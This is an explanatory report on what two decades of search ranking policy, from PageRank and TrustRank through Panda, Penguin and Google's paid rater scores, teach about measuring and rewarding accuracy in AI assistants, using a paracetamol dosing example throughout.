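# What two decades of search ranking policy teach about making AI assistants care about accuracy

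## How search engines and AI assistants arrive at an answer

A search engine takes a few words from a user and returns links to relevant web pages. Search ranking policy is how the company that runs the engine decides which pages come first. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes a question in ordinary language and writes a reply. Many people now ask both the same questions. Google, founded in 1998, and its rivals have had more than two decades to work out what counts as a good result, how to measure it, and how to protect the measurement from people who profit by cheating. Developers of AI assistants face the same problems with a product that works differently.

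Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common painkiller, and too much of it can damage the liver. *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, gives the dose for the usual 500mg tablets as one or two at a time, at least four hours apart, with a maximum of eight (4 grams) in 24 hours. A person who weighs less than 50kg may need a lower dose, and people should avoid taking the tablets with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as some cold and flu remedies.

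### The question in a search engine

Much of what outsiders know about how Google's search engine works comes from an antitrust case that the US government brought against the company. In its findings of fact, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) described the steps from the web to the results page. Long before anyone types a query, a program called a crawler starts with a list of websites, copies their pages, and follows the links to further pages. It keeps going back because the web keeps changing. The copies go into an index, a searchable database of hundreds of billions of pages, and a page that isn't in the index will hardly ever reach a user.

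When the query arrives, software corrects the spelling and adds synonyms, so a page about "acetaminophen" can match a question about paracetamol. Retrieval then narrows what may be millions of possible matches to tens of thousands. A further cut leaves several hundred pages for detailed scoring, and the ten or so with the highest scores appear on the first page of results.

The scoring uses ranking signals: numbers that the engine computes for a page, or for a page and a query together. Google has more than 100 raw signals, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a court exhibit with notes of a conversation between Nayak and an expert witness. PageRank, which rates a page by the links that lead to it, is an old one. Navboost counts how often users clicked on a page after a given query over the past 13 months. Google combines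 raw signals into a few top-level ones by a weighted sum of logarithms:

top-level signal = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + …

Each s is a raw signal and each w is its weight. Because of the logarithm, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount whatever its starting value. If the signal is a count of links, a page that goes from 1,000 links to 2,000 gains as much as one that goes from 10 to 20. Engineers also shape each signal so that increasing it can only move a page's rank in one direction. The search engine then combines the top-level signals into a single score and orders the links by it.

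The weights change with the query. Google's *How results are automatically generated* gives the example of freshness, which counts for more in a search for news than in a search for a dictionary definition. For health questions Google puts extra weight on signs of expertise and trustworthiness. The user sees a page of links, sometimes with advertisements or boxes of facts around them, and still has to open a link or at least read the excerpt under it.

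### The question in an assistant

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a short word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A year after its findings on search, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled on remedies in the same case and described how developers make such a model. They first pretrain it on huge amounts of text, mostly public web pages, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until its predictions fit that text. Google pretrains its Gemini models partly on pages that its search crawler collected, so a search engine and an assistant can start from much the same web pages.

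A search engine's index holds copies of web pages, while a language model holds only parameters, and some of the text it was trained on is lost. A model is fairly reliable on facts that appeared often in training and less reliable on obscure ones. The daily limit for paracetamol is on a great many pages, so a model will probably state it correctly. It is less likely to give the right limit for a rare drug, but it will still produce a plausible sentence. People in the field call a false statement of this kind a hallucination. A model also has no information about events after its training data ends, and retraining takes weeks or months.

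Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. It might follow a question about paracetamol with three more questions, as on a forum page. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of the replies they want. They then use preference training to make it more likely to give the kinds of answer that people, or models used in their place, preferred.

Many assistants can also search. Software turns the user's question into a query, sends it to a search engine, and gives the model text from the results to base its answer on. This is called grounding. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that grounding makes hallucination less common but does not eliminate it. A grounded answer can be no better than the search behind it. Google grounds Gemini with a system called FastSearch, which is faster than its main search engine but retrieves fewer documents and ranks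 them less well.

How often an AI assistant searches the web before answering depends on the model and the topic. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In conversations that users donated to the study, assistants searched less often for health questions than for travel questions, so an assistant may well answer a question about dosage using only what it learned in training.

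Searching did not always help. The researchers reran the prompts for which a model had searched, this time with search off. GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 3.29 to 3.41. An AI judge gave these scores, and on the study's quality measures it came within one point of human graders only 67% to 77% of the time. Claude's small rise is therefore weak evidence that search did harm, but GPT's drop is large enough to take seriously.

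### Relevance, authority and accuracy

A page is relevant if it is about the question, authoritative if it comes from a source that people have reason to trust, and accurate if what it states is true. The NHS page is all three, which makes these qualities easy to confuse.

An article on a website called The Donut Whole illustrates relevance alone. It addresses almost exactly the question in the example, but the site has no evident medical standing and the article contradicts itself. It gives the correct maximum of 4,000mg, then wrongly equates this with four standard 500mg tablets, which come to 2,000mg. A few lines later it correctly equates the maximum with four 1,000mg tablets. A reader who trusts the wrong line merely takes too little, but the opposite error, eight 1,000mg tablets, would double the limit. A famous hospital's old leaflet about another drug, with a dose that later research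 overturned, would have authority alone. An anonymous hobbyist who correctly reports the boiling point of water is accurate, but has no authority and says nothing relevant to paracetamol.

Search companies can measure relevance fairly directly by comparing the words of the query and the page, but truth is harder to measure. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, wrote in a 2019 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable that "machines can't tell the 'accuracy' of content." Google concedes that its systems often cannot determine from the words or images alone whether something is incorrect. It relies instead on signals of authority, reasoning that sites with expertise in a subject are less likely to publish falsehoods about it.

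Rand Fishkin, a search marketing specialist, objected in Search Engine Land's *Content accuracy is not a ranking factor* that Google already extracts facts such as filmographies, so machines can assign some level of accuracy. A month after Sullivan's post, his colleague Gary Illyes told a conference that accuracy is a ranking factor, according to Search Engine Land's *When parsing ‘Googlespeak’ is a distraction*. By 2024 Sullivan was writing about systems that "try to detect if content has reliable information", and about consensus on facts, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024) collected. These statements conflict less than they seem to. Software can check whether a page agrees with other pages. Agreement is evidence of truth, and often good evidence, but a widely copied mistake would pass the same check.

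*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a paper by Google researchers, compared websites' authority with their factual accuracy. The researchers extracted simple facts, such as a person's country of birth, from more than two billion web pages and estimated what share of each site's facts was correct. They compared these estimates with PageRank for 2,000 random sites and found the two "almost orthogonal", meaning that you can tell almost nothing about one score from the other. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for correct facts. The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with high factual scores. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. PageRank is only one signal of authority, and the method covers only facts simple enough to extract.

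A relevant page can also be inaccurate. In 2021 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition, asked teams to build search systems for health questions that would rank correct information above misinformation. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored pages separately for usefulness, correctness and credibility, according to *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021). Each system then got one score for how closely its ranking matched an ideal ranking of helpful pages, and another for how closely it matched a ranking of harmful ones. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (Zhang, Naderi and colleagues, 2022) gives the results for the automatic systems. The system best at finding helpful pages scored 0.203 for help and 0.168 for harm. The system with the lowest harm score, 0.022, scored 0.006 for help because it had found almost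 no pages of either kind.

In the team's tests of single components, a model trained only to judge usefulness reached a surprisingly wide gap of 0.053 between help and harm, compared with 0.043 for the best system in the competition. Relevance evidently carries some information about correctness, but far too little to replace checking for it.

### What changes when the system writes the answer

A search engine selects from pages that other people wrote. If the top result gives the wrong dose, the page's author made the error, and the engine's fault is ranking the page so high. An assistant writes its own answer, so it can be wrong even when every source is right, for example by applying the limit for 500mg tablets to 1,000mg ones. Assistants therefore need a test that search ranking didn't need, one for claim fidelity, which is whether the page cited for a statement supports it. Amani and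 colleagues split assistants' replies into single claims and looked for support in the pages that each search had returned. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support. Those claims were also the least factual, scoring 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT's claims that had a supporting citation right beside them.

A list of results also lets the reader compare sources. Somebody who sees The Donut Whole's four tablets next to the eight that both HSE, Ireland's health service, and NHS Fife (2025) give will notice that the sources disagree. A single written answer hides the disagreement unless the assistant reports it. Readers can usually open the references, but Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that people seldom do. In their study, 12 students judged the accuracy of replies from nine assistants. On every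 system the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample was very small and no group used a search engine, so the study doesn't show how much more the students would have compared sources if they had been given a list of results.

Search engines and AI assistants also differ in how they use human ratings. Google pays more than 10,000 people to score sample results but states that these scores are "not used directly in our ranking algorithms". Engineers mostly use them to check whether the system as a whole is working, and in aggregate the scores help refine how it judges quality. A rater who wrongly marks down the NHS page does not directly lower its ranking. In preference training, raters' judgments change the model's parameters, and the same parameters produce every reply, including replies on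 subjects that no rater saw. If raters like a confident tone in answers about cooking, the model may also use that tone in answers about drug doses.

### Caring about accuracy, and Goodhart's law

In this report, an assistant "cares about accuracy" if its developers reward correct answers and warranted doubt when they train it, test it and decide what to release, whatever the model's inner motives. In the example, these developers would score "eight 500mg tablets, less for some people" above a smoother reply with the wrong number. They would also score an assistant higher for admitting it doesn't know than for guessing confidently about a drug with hardly any published evidence.

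Nobody can check the truth of billions of pages or replies one by one, so companies use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. Search engines use links as a proxy for trustworthiness, and AI developers use raters' approval as a proxy for a good answer. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

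Nayak told the US Department of Justice about a Google signal that rated a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. This worked while people linked to pages they found useful. Once a high rank brought in advertising money, businesses built content farms, large sites full of useless material made only to appear in search results and show advertisements. Since a favourable signal can only push a page up, anyone who could easily raise it gained by doing so. Google's engineers had to develop new signals to bring better pages back to the top.

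The law holds even when nobody cheats. Write a rater's score as P = G + E, where G is the answer's true quality and E is the rater's error. If G and E are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, answers with score P have an average quality of P/2, so on average half of a top-scoring answer's apparent lead is rating error. A developer who generates a thousand answers and trains the model towards the highest-scoring one is therefore also training it towards whatever makes raters score an answer too highly.

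## Links as votes, and the spam that followed, 1998–2012

The search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mostly by the words on them, and the results were often poor. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Google's founders, Brin and Page, introduced their prototype, reports that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial engines listed its own home page among the first ten results for its own name. A search for "Bill Clinton" brought up a page that held a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks", because word matching favours very short pages that contain the query and little else. The paper also reports that some companies already made a business of manipulating search engines, and that publishers abused any text that readers couldn't see.

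An author can easily write anything about his own page, so his words are weak evidence that the page is good. Links are better evidence because they usually come from other people. Matt Cutts, who later led Google's work against spam, explained in *The role of humans in Google search* that the people who create links help Google judge how important a page is.

### How PageRank works

PageRank treats a link as a vote, but not all votes count equally. A page with a high score has more to give, and it divides what it gives equally among the pages it links to. The score of a page p is

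PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d. Dividing it by N makes the scores add up to 1 and doesn't change the order of the pages.

A page's PageRank is the share of time that a person surfing the web at random would spend on it in the long run. At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web.

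Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

A computer can start by giving every page a score of one third and recalculate until the scores settle, at about 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores higher because it gets the whole vote of C, the strongest page, while B gets only half of A's vote. Brin and Page could do this calculation for 26 million pages in a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

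*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), the technical report on the method, describes the score as a measure of "human interest and attention". People pay attention to gossip as well as to useful pages, which fits the later finding by Google's researchers that popular gossip sites had high PageRanks and poor factual accuracy.

Now suppose that B's owner puts up ten empty pages, each with a single link to B. Nobody links to them, but the random surfer still lands on them when he gets bored, so each has a score of 0.15/13, or about 0.012, and passes 85% of it to B. B's score rises to about 0.238, while A's falls to 0.303 and C's to 0.343, because the scores must still add up to 1. B's score has gone from 55% of A's to 79%, although B's content hasn't changed.

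The trick also works on a large web. An empty page adds 0.85 × 0.15/N to its target's score, and the average page has a score of 1/N, so ten empty pages add about 1.3 times the average page's score and a thousand add about 128 times. People in the trade call these sets of pages link farms. The pages cost almost nothing to make, and a high rank is worth a lot. The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011) cites a study by Daniel Ruby of the advertising network Chitika, in which the top result drew 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice the share of the second. People will build link farms as long as the extra visitors bring in more money than the pages cost.

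### Trust from hand-checked sites

Brin and Page had mentioned in passing a possible defense, which was to let the bored surfer jump only to one page or a chosen group, making it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) turned a version of this idea into a method against spam. A person checks a small set of seed sites by hand. The formula stays the same except for its first term, which becomes (1 − d) divided by the number of good seeds for each good seed, and zero for every other site. All trust therefore starts at the good seeds. It shrinks with each link it travels along, and a site with many links passes less through each of them.

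Suppose A is the only seed in the three-page web. A then scores about 0.452, B 0.192 and C 0.356. The ten empty pages score zero and pass nothing on, so they don't change B's score. To raise it, B's owner needs a link from a page that already has some trust.

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. To test it, the researchers took the several billion pages that AltaVista, a leading search engine of the time, had indexed as of August 2003 and grouped them into about 31 million sites. They wanted seed sites from which trust could spread widely, so they reversed every link and ran PageRank, which then gave high scores to sites that led to many others. Many of the top sites were spam. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, partly to look well connected. The researchers removed every site that the major web directories didn't list,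 which cut the top 25,000 to roughly 7,900. They then examined the 1,250 highest-ranked of these by hand and accepted only 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company.

The researchers sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal total scores, so the top group held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and could use 748 of the 1,000, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and so were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed in place.

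TrustRank helped much less in the middle of the list. If a search engine kept only the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sample sites it kept would be good, compared with 82% if it kept everything, and it would lose 45% of the good ones. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero however good they were. The first author judged all the sample sites himself, after watching search companies' experts at work. He looked for attempts to deceive search engines and didn't check whether a site's contents were true, so the result is about spam and provides little evidence about accuracy.

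### Closing the comment section

A link from a good site to a bad one breaks TrustRank's assumption. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' example of seven web pages, one such link gave a spam page a score of 0.13, slightly above one good page's 0.12. Spammers could attract these links by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, on pages that also contained hidden links to their spam. More simply, they could post their links on a message board or under a blog article.

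Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) asked makers of blog software to add the attribute "nofollow" automatically to any link that a visitor could create. Google would then give that link no credit in its ranking. This removed the reward for spam without penalizing the blog or the linked page, but it also denied credit to links from honest commenters. Yahoo and MSN Search supported the plan, as did WordPress, LiveJournal and many other blogging services.

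Comment spam didn't stop, because spammers can use programs to post with almost no effort, and readers can still click on links that search engines ignore. Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for webmasters because they were mostly off-topic or spam, as Search Engine Land reported in *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*. By ignoring so many links, Google also lost their text, which describes the pages they point to, and evidence about how spammers link. Google (2019) therefore began to treat nofollow as a hint it could disregard, though it expected to keep denying credit to most such links.

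PageRank seems to have moved in TrustRank's direction. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described it as a signal of "distance from a known good source" when he spoke to an expert witness in the antitrust case over Google's search business, according to another court exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). That description is closer to TrustRank's use of seed sites than to the 1998 formula, in which a link from any page counts as a vote. Kim gave no date for the change and didn't mention TrustRank, so Google may have made the change without drawing on it. Under the measure Kim described, a link from an empty page far from any trusted site would not bring its target closer to a good source.

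### Content farms and Panda

By the late 2000s, the harder problem was shallow text that read more like ordinary prose than the spam it replaced. Google's spam team had learned to deal with pages of "random gibberish", engineer Amit Singhal said in an interview that McGee quoted in *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*. A new indexing system that Google launched in 2010 made the problem worse because it collected pages much faster, including bad ones.

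Much of this prose came from the content farms that Nayak described. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents per article and turned out thousands of articles on each topic. At that price, an article needs to earn only a little from advertising to make a profit. Demand Media, the best-known company of this kind, was producing thousands of articles a day from popular search terms, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011). When Demand Media went public that year, investors valued it at more than $1.5 billion. Kim had started a page-quality team at Google around 2008 in response to the farms.

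The result most noticed by outsiders was Panda, a change to the ranking system that Google launched in the United States in February 2011. Google kept the signals secret so that publishers couldn't tailor their pages to them, but it published 23 questions of the sort its engineers asked themselves while writing such algorithms, in *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011). The questions included whether readers would trust the information in an article, whether they would give the site their credit card number, whether they would trust its information for a health-related query, and whether the article had factual errors. McGee reported that Google also gave questions to outside testers when it reviewed the change.

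Software can't answer such questions directly. It can learn to predict how people would answer them, and a patent that Christopher Pennock, Jeremy Hylton and Corinna Cortes filed for Google in 2008 describes how. An article about it, *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?*, sets out the procedure. Raters score a sample of sites from 1 to 5. For the same sites, software collects signals that it can measure, such as the amount of copied text, the correctness of spelling and grammar, the layout, and the number of blank pages. A model then learns how the signals relate to the scores and assigns a predicted score to sites that no rater has seen. In a simple version, engineers choose the function f that makes

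Σ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

as small as possible, where rᵢ is the raters' score for site i and xᵢ stands for its signals. With a cut-off below which a site counts as poor, the function becomes a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes.

Nobody outside Google can confirm that Panda worked exactly like this, but the patent resembles what Google said about Panda. Another patent, *Prediction of human ratings or rankings of information retrieval quality* (Cortes and Riley, 2015), describes a similar model that predicts human ratings of documents. Kim also said that for most signals Google fits a curve to data that can include page content, clicks and raters' labels.

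Cutts gave a different impression in the video *Do human “quality raters” influence which sites are impacted by Panda?* He said that raters only compared two sets of results, one with the change and one without it, and that their verdicts did not directly affect the algorithm. The two accounts are compatible if he meant that no rater can lower a particular site's ranking by giving it a bad mark. They conflict, at least about the kind of signals Kim described, if he meant that raters' judgments never went into the signals.

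AI developers use much the same design in a reward model, which learns from a sample of human judgments to score answers that no human has read. Google's version shows how this method can miss factual errors. The questions for Panda cover them, but none of the signals listed above involves checking a fact. A model built on those signals can learn that trusted health sites have clean spelling and original text, and would then give a good score to a well-edited, original article with the wrong dose of paracetamol.

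Panda noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). A week earlier, Google had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda didn't use this data, but it addressed 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. Google called this "strong independent confirmation" of the benefit to users. It is decent evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites Panda also caught, since a change that demoted half the web might have caught most of the blocked sites too.

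In April Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide. It also began to use the blocking data in its algorithms in some high-confidence cases, affecting about 2% more US queries (Google, 2011). That gave the system more information, but the blocks were no longer a fully independent test of it. In August Panda reached most other languages, where it typically changed 6–9% of queries (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011). Google later wrote 32 pages of instructions on page quality for its raters (Search Engine Land, *Google Search Quality Raters Instructions Gain New “Page Quality” Guidelines*).

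### Damage to honest sites

Google warned that under Panda, poor content on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole site, and advised owners to improve weak pages, merge them, delete them or move them to another domain. Each extra 50-cent article on a content farm could now hurt the rankings of the rest. But a careful writer could also lose readers because of other articles on the same site. Suite101 complained that it hadn't deserved its demotion.

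Recovery was slow. Blind Five Year Old's *Panda and Big Data* quotes a report by Danny Sullivan, then a journalist, that the analysis took too much computing power to run all the time. Owners who had cleaned up their sites had to wait for the next run. Cutts told WNYC Studios in 2011 that owners could ask for a review if Google's staff had penalized their site by hand, or post in a forum that Google employees watched if a change in the algorithm had lowered its rank. Cutts also admitted that "any change will have some losses", and hoped for many more wins.

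It is hard to say how many losses there were, because Google announced the share of queries that each update changed but not the share of demoted sites that deserved better. Its percentages count changes that an ordinary user might notice, whether or not they improved the results. Cutts explained in 2012 that a change in the top five results is more noticeable than a change in tenth place.

### Bought links and Penguin

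While Google was preparing Panda, it had an embarrassing case of link spam, the older problem. The retailer J.C. Penney ranked first for a surprisingly wide range of products. The New York Times asked a specialist to find out why, and he found links to Penney's pages on thousands of unrelated websites, many of which seemed to contain nothing but links. Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme That Causes Plummeting Rankings* adds that most of the links had very descriptive wording, which mattered because Google had from the start treated the words of a link as a description of the page it leads to.

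After the newspaper presented its evidence, Google confirmed that the scheme broke its rules. The Drum reported that one evening in February 2011, Penney ranked first for "living room furniture" at seven o'clock and 68th by nine. Penney dismissed its search consultants. In the same week that Google launched Panda, Cutts acted against another retailer, Overstock, which had reportedly rewarded college students for links.

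These shops sold furniture, so their pages were relevant, and a searcher who landed on one might have been satisfied. The links were still false evidence, because they looked like thousands of independent recommendations of Penney when somebody had arranged them. A newspaper, rather than Google, exposed the scheme, which suggests that Google's automatic defenses in early 2011 were weak against well-funded link schemes.

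In April 2012, Google announced Penguin, an update that lowered the rankings of sites that appeared to break its rules (Google, 2012). Its targets included link schemes and keyword stuffing, the unnaturally frequent repetition of search terms. One of Google's examples was a page of text that software had scrambled beyond recognition, with links on unrelated subjects. Penguin noticeably changed the results for about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, one of the languages with more spam. In practice, it mainly hit sites with too many poor links pointing to them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012).

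This made buying links riskier. If a search engine ignores a bought link, the buyer loses only its price and can try again. If the link can lower the site's ranking, the buyer also risks losing the site's existing traffic. Honest owners face this risk too, because they can't control who links to them and may not know what a consultant has done in their name. Google conceded that many of the affected sites wouldn't look like spam without deep analysis or expertise, which makes it hard for outsiders to spot a wrongful demotion.

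Penguin didn't end link spam. Google released further versions, and the fourth launch, in May 2013, still affected 2.3% of English-language queries in the US (Cutts, 2013, *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*). Spam returned in far greater volume once AI made text easy to produce.

Links became a worse measure of quality as soon as a fake one earned more than it cost. Google discards signals that become less useful as the web changes, according to Nayak in the US Department of Justice's exhibit, but PageRank still feeds into its measure of quality. It probably survived because defenses against spam made useful links expensive to fake. Developers can't raise the cost of faking in preference training, since a model can produce another thousand attempts at an answer for very little money. They have to make the false answer score worse than the true one, which requires a person or program to check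 the facts.

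## Paid raters as the measure of quality, 2000s–2025

Engineers can't rely on a search engine's own ranking signals to judge whether its ranking is good. J.C. Penney's pages looked excellent by links alone until the evening Google demoted them. Engineers need an outside measure, and Google gets its main one from people it pays to score search results.

The method is older than the web. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to compare ways of indexing scientific papers. They collected 1,400 papers, mostly on aerodynamics, and 225 questions, and had people judge which papers were relevant to each question. Anyone could then score another retrieval system on the same questions without going back to the judges.

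TREC, the research competition that later ran the task on health misinformation, has used this design since 1992 on far larger collections. These collections are too large for anyone to judge every document against every question, so TREC's assessors judge only the documents that competing systems rank near the top, and the scoring usually treats all others as irrelevant. People in the field call this offline evaluation because it needs no live users.

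### Scoring a ranked list

A common score for a ranked list is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. A judge gives each result a grade g, say from 0 for useless to 3 for excellent. The formula turns the grade into a gain of 2^g − 1, so grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7. It then reduces the gain of results further down the list, which fewer people will read:

DCG = Σ (2^gᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

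Here gᵢ is the grade of the result in position i. The nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order of the same results, so a perfect ranking has an nDCG of 1.

Take four pages with grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An engine that shows them in the order 3, 2, 0, 1 has made one small mistake near the bottom:

DCG = 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 + 1/2.322 = 9.32

The best order would give a DCG of 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 + 0 = 9.39, so the nDCG is 0.993. If the engine shows the useless page first, in the order 0, 3, 2, 1, the DCG drops to 6.35 and the nDCG to 0.676.

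Now suppose the query is about the daily limit for paracetamol, and the page in first place is clear, well written and exactly on the subject, but gives double the safe dose. A judge who grades only relevance gives it a 3, and the list still scores 0.993. A judge who knows the limit and treats a wrong dose as useless gives it a 0. The same four pages in the same order then have grades of 0, 2, 0 and 1, and the list scores 0.640. The formula uses only the grades, so whether the error lowers the score depends on what the judge knows and what the instructions tell the judge to count.

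Even a score of 0.640 is generous, because the lowest possible gain is zero, so a dangerous page lowers the score no more than an empty one does. TREC's health task dealt with this by scoring harm and help separately.

### When judges disagree

Judges often disagree about which documents are relevant, but their disagreements can have little effect on how search systems compare. Ellen Voorhees, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000) by having additional assessors judge documents from an earlier TREC competition. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors called relevant, both called only 42% to 49% relevant. Yet when she ranked the competing systems by different assessors' judgments, the order hardly changed. The average correlation between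 the rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.938, which means that only about 3% of pairs of systems swapped places.

This is mostly because a strict judge lowers every system's score, and a judge's odd opinions favor different systems on different queries. Averaging removes most of that noise. If the errors on different queries are independent, averaging over 15,000 queries divides the typical error by about 122, the square root of 15,000.

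Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Douglas Oard, a University of Maryland professor who testified for the government in the antitrust case against Google, compared such errors to a bathroom scale that is always two pounds off (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings*, 2023). Weighing yourself a hundred times on that scale won't correct the error, just as hiring more raters won't help if most of them believe the same medical myth. Voorhees studied judgments of relevance, so her reassuring result isn't evidence that factual mistakes cancel out.

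### Google's raters and the IS score

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, described the company's version of the method in court on October 18, 2023 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). Google had about 16,000 raters around the world, consistent with its public figure of more than 10,000. Raters have to read a manual of about 160 pages and take a test on it before they score anything.

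The raters' scores go into the IS ("information satisfaction") score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is Google's most important measure of search quality. It covers both how relevant the results are and whether they come from reliable sources. Google also tracks reliability separately with a page quality (PQ) score, and its search team sets yearly goals for both scores. Tracking it separately is sensible because a large gain in relevance could otherwise hide a loss of reliability.

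Nayak explained the procedure that afternoon, under cross-examination by the government's lawyer Kenneth Dintzer (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, October 18, 2023). Google draws a sample of real queries, typically about 15,000, and raters score the results for all of them. Google combines these scores into one for each query and then into one for the whole set. To test an idea for improving the ranking, an engineer runs the same queries through the changed system. Most of the results will already have scores, though their order may have changed, so Google reuses those scores and sends only the new results to raters.

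This makes experiments very cheap. Engineers can run them with little or no approval, and one bar on a chart shown in court represented 616,386 experiments. But a stored score can go out of date, because a page that was correct when a rater saw it may be wrong after the advice changes.

One version of the score, IS4@5, covers the first five items on the results page. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), a set of court slides, lists their weights as 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, so the first item has 44% of the total weight and the fifth only 9%. If three boxes of images, videos or facts come first, followed by two web pages, the pages have just 20% of the weight between them, and both could get much worse without moving the score far. Google has another version that counts only the top five web pages.

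A one-point change in IS is hard to interpret. Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point, which he offered to show that half a point is a lot. The figure could also mean that other pages can replace Wikipedia for most queries, or that raters don't much mind when a weaker page does.

An average also doesn't show which queries got worse. If the IS score is a plain average over 15,000 queries, 75 queries dropping from a perfect 100 to 0 would lower it by the same half-point. A single such drop would lower it by less than 0.007 points, too little to notice. Google has some protection against this, since Nayak said in a deposition that his team often studies individual queries with low scores. But a query only gets a low score if the rater realizes that something is wrong.

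### Side-by-side tests

Raters also compare results with and without a change, as Cutts described, in what Google calls side-by-side tests. Oard gave a good reason for using these tests as well as scores. Judges at a diving competition often give the same dive different scores, but people are fairly good at telling which of two dives was better. Google runs far fewer side-by-side tests because they cost more. Every new pair of results pages needs a fresh comparison, while a stored score for a page can be reused in many experiments.

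Google uses them for more important decisions. In 2017 it considered cutting the history of clicks behind its Navboost signal from 18 months to 13. Before making the change, it ran a side-by-side test along with an experiment on a random sample of traffic and a test on live users.

Google also used paid raters early in the Covid pandemic. In April 2020, Ben Gomes, then head of search, put "Query sets and side-by-sides on key COVID queries" first in a list of priorities. Nayak replied by e-mail that his team had already compared Google with Bing on such queries, that Google did very well overall, and that the team was examining the queries where Google had lost. This was a sensible way to find weak results quickly. But a win over Bing showed only that raters preferred Google's results, and at that time they had few settled facts about the disease to check the results against.

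### What raters miss

Google's staff have long known that raters judge some things poorly. Oard showed the court an internal document from 2018 warning that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge popularity. A document from 2021 added that raters sometimes undervalue fresh results because they either don't look closely enough at dates or don't know what was happening when the user searched. Another from that year told staff to treat the IS score as "an approximation of user utility" and to look for real value to users.

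The query "nice pictures", which Google discussed in 2018, shows the problem with freshness. On most days the user probably wants attractive images, but on the day of the terrorist attack in Nice, France, many people who typed those words wanted news and photographs of the attack. A rater who sees the query weeks later, without its date, could easily mark the right results as wrong.

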